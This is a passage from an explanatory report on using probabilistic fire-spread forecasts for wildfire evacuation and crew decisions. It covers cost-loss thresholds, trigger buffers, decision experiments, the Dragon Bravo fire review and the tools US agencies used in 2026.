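The example so far assumes that people can leave instantly. If evacuation takes four hours, they are safe only when the fire takes longer than that to arrive, so the commander needs the share of members in which it arrives sooner. Suppose that of the 12 members in which the fire reaches the town, one has it arriving between two and four hours from now, two in the fifth hour, three in the sixth and six later.

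An order given now fails in one member. Its expected loss is 1 for the evacuation plus $0.01\times20=0.2$ for people being caught by the fire, a total of 1.2. Waiting makes failure more likely but gives the commander time to learn more. The last column of the table covers the case where a new observation shows for certain whether the fire will reach the town, and the commander orders an evacuation only if it will.

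| Order given | Members in which people are caught | Average cost if nothing new is learned | Average cost if the observation settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1.2 | – |
| In one hour | 3 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| In two hours | 6 | 2.2 | 1.32 |
| Never | 12 | 2.4 | – |

Waiting one hour for a decisive observation is the best choice here. Waiting two hours is worse than leaving now, however good the observation. Most real observations are less decisive, and waiting an hour for one is worthwhile only if it would let the commander rule out at least 45% of the fires that would have missed the town, without ruling out any that would have reached it.

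This calculation depends on when the fires arrive, but the burn probability for the end of the day is 12% whether they arrive in three hours or twelve. A network that outputs the burn probability for each hour provides enough information, even if it isn't generative.

### Evacuation trigger zones

Emergency managers can do much of this work before a fire starts. Larsen, Dennison and colleagues (2011) define an evacuation trigger buffer as a boundary set in advance around a community. When a fire crosses the boundary, managers recommend evacuation. From any point on it, a fire would reach the community in the time people need to leave.

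The 2018 fire at Mati in Greece spread at an average of 35 m a minute. At that speed, a community that needs 75 minutes should have its boundary 2.6 km away. The fire's fastest bursts reached 110 m a minute, and a fire that kept up that speed would need a boundary 8.3 km away. A planner with one boundary has to choose between these two distances.

In an early application, *WUIVAC* (Dennison, Cova and Moritz, 2007) used the strongest wind from each of 16 directions in eight years of measurements near Julian, California, to draw the line at which an approaching fire triggers evacuation. This is cautious and needs little computing, but it puts the line where it should be on the worst day on record. On ordinary days, it would prompt evacuations for many fires that would take far longer to arrive.

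The time people need to evacuate is also uncertain. Li, Cova and Dennison (2019) estimated it with a traffic simulation, whereas earlier methods relied on a decision maker's judgement.

Each run in an ensemble has its own wind, fuel moisture and evacuation time, so each gives its own evacuation boundary. For any point on the map, planners can count the share of runs in which a fire there would reach the community before everyone had left. If they order an evacuation when a fire crosses the line where that share is 5%, they accept a one-in-twenty chance that the fire will arrive too soon. Moving the line outwards lowers that chance but adds evacuations for fires that would never have arrived. Kalogeropoulos, Mitchell and colleagues built a program of this kind, k-PERIL, and applied it to Roxborough Park in Colorado. It also shows the directions from which an approaching fire would make the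 boundary most uncertain.

Kalogeropoulos, in *Avoiding Dire Wildfire Evacuations with Probabilistic Trigger Boundaries*, turns the comparison into one number. If the time available has mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the time required has mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the reliability index is

$$\beta=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_R^2}}.$$

When the time available and the time required are normal and independent, $\beta$ determines the chance that people get out in time. With 120 ± 25 minutes available and 75 ± 6 required, $\beta$ is 1.75 and the chance of being caught is 4.0%. The safety factor is $\beta$ rescaled to equal 1 at the 95th percentile. Kalogeropoulos describes a factor of 1 as zero risk of entrapment, but if the 95th percentile means a 95% chance of getting out, one evacuation in twenty would still fail.

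The test case was Mati, where 104 people died. Kalogeropoulos ran about 500 fire simulations and took the evacuation times from four earlier studies. The safety factor was already below 1 at first detection, so by this analysis even an immediate evacuation order could not have been fully safe. Faster detection or better roads might have helped.

This analysis understates the uncertainty in evacuation times. The four studies gave values from 57 to 89 minutes, which Kalogeropoulos represented with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 6. A value of 57 would then be three standard deviations below the mean, which should almost never happen in a set of four. A standard deviation of about 12 fits the range better. In the example above, using 12 minutes would raise the chance of being caught from 4.0% to 5.2%, above a 5% threshold.

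Normal distributions also fit arrival times poorly when many simulated fires never arrive. A forecaster with a live ensemble can avoid them by sampling an evacuation time for each member and counting the members in which the fire arrives before the evacuation is finished.

### One crew and two sites

The decisions above concern one town, so they depend only on when the fire might reach it. Predicting whether a town will lose both its roads requires the joint distribution of fire arrival times at several places, and deciding where to place a crew can require it too.

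Suppose a fire has a 30% chance of reaching a pumping station and a 30% chance of reaching a school, and there is one crew. If the crew stays at the school, the school is saved, but the pumping station is lost if the fire reaches it. If the crew waits at a junction between the two, it can go to either site but not both, and has an 80% chance of arriving in time to save that site. The table gives the average number of sites lost.

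| Chance that the fire reaches both sites | Crew stays at one site | Crew waits at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 9% (independent) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 30% (always together) | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The burn-probability map is the same in all three rows. The crew should wait at the junction if the chance that the fire reaches both sites is below 22.5%, and stay at one site if it is higher. An analyst with an ensemble of whole fires can estimate that chance by counting the members in which both sites burn.

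The crew's 80% chance of success in this example is also a forecast. The US Forest Service's *Seven days ahead* (2026) describes research, done with managers of the Okanogan–Wenatchee National Forest, on the chance that a fireline will hold. That chance can change substantially with wind, humidity, vegetation and terrain, so a planner who treats it as fixed may send a crew to a line that will fail that afternoon.

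Choosing among several fires is the same problem on a larger scale. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) describes the work of a team including Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington. The team predicts how several fires would develop over two weeks under different levels of firefighting, then uses an optimisation model to recommend where crews should go. This requires a forecast of what each fire would do if crews were sent there, which a network trained on past fires can get wrong because crews go where the danger is greatest.

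### What people do with a stated probability

Most of the evidence that people can use probabilities comes from experiments about icy roads. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, participants in three experiments managed a road maintenance company and decided each winter night whether to pay to salt the roads. Over 120 trials, they saw a single temperature forecast, a forecast with its uncertainty, a recommendation, or the last two together. The researchers were testing whether people put off a precaution when they learn that the danger is unlikely, a concern that applies directly to evacuation.

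Grounds, in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, summarises earlier work as suggesting that people make better decisions in such tasks when they have probabilities. LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that this contradicts what much older research in cognitive psychology implied. But people do not all benefit equally. In Grounds's own three studies, participants who were better with numbers tended to do better.

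These tasks differ greatly from decisions made during a fire. The participants made the same kind of decision many times, so they could learn from feedback, and their mistakes cost them only pretend money. An incident commander may have to decide whether to evacuate a town only once in a career. The experiments show that ordinary people can understand a probability, but they are weak evidence of how people use one when the stakes are high and the situation is new.

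Experiments with fire maps are closer to the real task, and in these the way a map displays risk can strongly affect decisions to evacuate. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) showed people the same risk in different forms and asked whether they would evacuate. Fewer people chose to evacuate when the map used transparency, with the colour fading as the risk fell. Changing the colour made no difference. Adding distinct borders between risk levels removed only part of the transparency effect.

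In *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, 81 people living near a volcano in New Zealand made decisions about a hypothetical eruption. Maps with zones running from low to high hazard led to more cautious decisions under pressure than maps of separate hazard footprints did, the opposite of the effect of the faded colours. The two studies differ in hazard, map style and participants, any of which might explain the different results. An agency that changes its colour scheme may change how many people leave, even if the forecast stays the same.

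Professional fire managers also depart from the cost-loss rule. In *Risk preferences in strategic wildfire decision making*, Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues (2013) asked US managers to choose between strategies for a series of hypothetical fires. The researchers found that managers may send too many resources when damage is unlikely or its possible size is small. How much managers respond to a change in probability also depends on whether the probability is close to 0 or 1.

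*Risk preferences, probability weighting, and strategy tradeoffs in wildfire management* (Hand, Wibbenmeyer and colleagues, 2015) used a similar design, in which each strategy had a good and a bad outcome with varying probabilities. Managers avoided risk and did not weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so their choices did not always minimise expected spending, property damage or exposure of firefighters. Giving some managers information about the risk of firefighter deaths generally moved their choices towards fewer aviation deaths, but it also made their weighting of probabilities less proportional.

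Someone responsible for one town has good reason to care about the worst case as well as the average, so avoiding risk can be reasonable. Weighting probabilities unevenly is harder to defend, because a fall in risk from 10% to 5% might then count for more or less than a fall from 50% to 45%, though both reduce the expected loss by the same amount.

Less is known about real incidents. Fillmore et al. (2023) studied how Forest Service managers in the Southwest use WFDSS, the federal decision system, and found little earlier research even though the system is widely used. The broadest survey covers Predictive Services, the US programme that supplies fire weather and fire danger outlooks. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which sets standards for American fire agencies, collected 490 responses through surveys and interviews. Its *Wildland Fire Predictive Services Program Review Report*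 (2023) describes the programme as widely used and a "driving force in decision-making", with gaps that limit its usefulness. These findings are based on what users told the reviewers, and they don't show whether the forecasts improved users' decisions.

### The Dragon Bravo fire

Lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on 4 July 2025. The fire burned 145,504 acres (58,900 ha) and destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge. One of the seven themes in the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026) is that critical information and predictive tools "were not readily used to make informed decisions".

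On 6 July the park superintendent chose to confine the fire within a set area instead of putting it out. The superintendent reaffirmed that strategy on 9 and 11 July, and the reviewers found no record that anyone had reassessed whether it could still work. During this period the fire crossed a road that managers had designated as a control line, and embers started new fires ahead of it. The buildings on the North Rim were not fully inside the planning area. A risk assessment on 11 July suggested that the fire had outgrown local capacity, but the park ordered a larger management team only after the fire had done serious damage.

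NWCG's *Documenting Your Assessment* advises analysts to review an assessment when a fire leaves the planning area, spreads beyond the contours of the FSPro ensemble, or behaves unexpectedly. A fire that crosses its control line and spreads by embers counts as unexpected behavior. Even an ensemble with rough probabilities helps here, because managers can compare the fire's growth with the expected range and notice when something has gone wrong.

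The Park Service first defended its decisions on the Grand Canyon fire by saying that a sudden wind shift had far exceeded forecasts, according to Montoya Bryan (2026), in *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*. A forecast that gave a range of winds would have given a commander more warning, if the range had included a shift like that. But the Department of the Interior concluded that the most consequential causes were weak governance, unclear authority and poor preparation, not environmental conditions. It also found that approvals for retardant and heavy equipment came late. A better forecast would not have fixed these management problems.

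Under the cost-loss rule, even a small risk could have justified a stronger response. Suppressing the fire cost about 141 million dollars. If ordering full suppression in the first week had cost an extra 5 million and had an even chance of avoiding that later bill, the avoided cost would average about 70 million and the threshold would be about 7%, without counting the lodge. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, but the threshold would stay below 15% if the extra cost doubled.

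Two members of the Grand Canyon wildfire review team have criticised unattributed changes to the report's text but agree with its recommendations (Firehouse, *Report Changes Criticized by Two on Team Probing Grand Canyon Wildfire*, 2026).

### Objections to giving incident teams probabilities

People often misread the 80% contour of an FSPro map as a perimeter, and may feel safe just outside it. An analyst can reduce this problem by first giving the chance that the fire will reach named places ("the school, 12% by midnight") and by showing a few whole fires from the ensemble beside the map. If all of these examples are typical, the team may plan only for the likely fire, so at least one should be a dangerous outlier, labelled with its rough probability.

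Incident teams also have little time. An earlier set of wildfire experiments paid 180 people according to how well they decided. Participants more often made the right decision to evacuate when they saw a number instead of a map, but under time pressure, people with numbers did significantly worse than people with maps. This is a good reason not to hand a commander a table of percentages when time is short, but a weaker reason to avoid probabilities altogether, because a team can agree its thresholds and trigger lines before the season. On the day, the commander then needs to know only whether the fire has crossed the line or the probability has passed the threshold.

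The number may also look more exact than it is. NWCG's *Verification, Calibration and Validation* explains that the near-term model in WFDSS lets a fire burn for 24 hours a day by default and tends to overestimate spread at night, so most analysts shorten the burning period by hand. A probability from a spread model therefore depends partly on an analyst's judgement. The commander can check how wrong the number would have to be to change the decision. If an ensemble gives 12% and the threshold is 5%, the town should leave even if the true chance is half as large. If the ensemble gives 6%, an error of that size would reverse the decision, and the commander should check the inputs more closely.

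Some ensembles are wrong by much more than a factor of two, such as those in Corsica that simulated fires many times too large. Errors this large are a reason for agencies to keep their forecasts and compare them with what burned. Switching to a single forecast would not help, because it would contain the same errors and give no sign of its uncertainty.

False alarms are the most serious practical problem, because acting on small probabilities produces many of them. If a town evacuated for 100 fires that each had a 12% chance of reaching it, about 88 evacuations would turn out unnecessary. Evacuating every time would cost less than staying every time, 100 units compared with 240, but the commander would have to defend the 88 evacuations in public.

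People may stop evacuating when told to if earlier warnings were false alarms. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which 354 psychology students decided whether to salt roads at a cost of 1,000 dollars a day. The researchers varied the rate of false alarms and found that warnings worked best when they included a probability. A person who hears "one chance in eight" has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens. This was a laboratory experiment with students who did not have to pack a car or leave animals behind, so the result may not hold for evacuations.

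A planner can also include lost trust in the cost of acting. If the harm each unnecessary evacuation does to future compliance raises the cost from 1 to 1.5, the threshold rises from 5% to 7.5%, and a 12% chance still justifies leaving. The formula doesn't cover blame, which falls on a particular person. Publishing the threshold in advance would help, since a commander could then show that the order followed an agreed policy.

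### What agencies use in 2026

American federal agencies still get their probability forecasts mainly from FSPro, which reruns a fire simulator under many weather sequences. The redesigned WFDSS became the official record for federal wildfires on 26 March 2025. According to WFDSS (2025), its developers gave FSPro priority over the other fire models because, unlike FARSITE and the others, it had no desktop or web alternative. FSPro works in the new system, though its weather queries still cause problems.

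The development team lost 80% of its staff for the 2026 fiscal year and planned no new features. It was still looking for ways to display the output of fire models. As of October 2025, maps and charts did not pass automatically into the decision document, so users had to capture them as images and paste them in. Officials also had to set their own reminders for reassessments because the system did not send any. These problems are mundane, but they could easily determine whether a probability reaches the person who decides, and a better ensemble would not fix them.

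NWCG's *Analytics Fire Support* (2025) advises crews and analysts to load several mobile programs before the fire season, including WindNinja for winds in complex terrain and Wildfire Analyst for fire behaviour.

Fire agencies use AI mostly for other tasks. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the new US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that agencies use it for detection, monitoring, and distributing and transferring information. Asked about research on where to send crews, he said it could help, "but I don't think we know yet to what degree". He also said a model might miss, for example, residents at the end of a road who have no vehicles and need help to leave. Those residents raise the loss in the cost-loss rule and lengthen the time required in the trigger calculation, and someone who knows the road has to supply both numbers.
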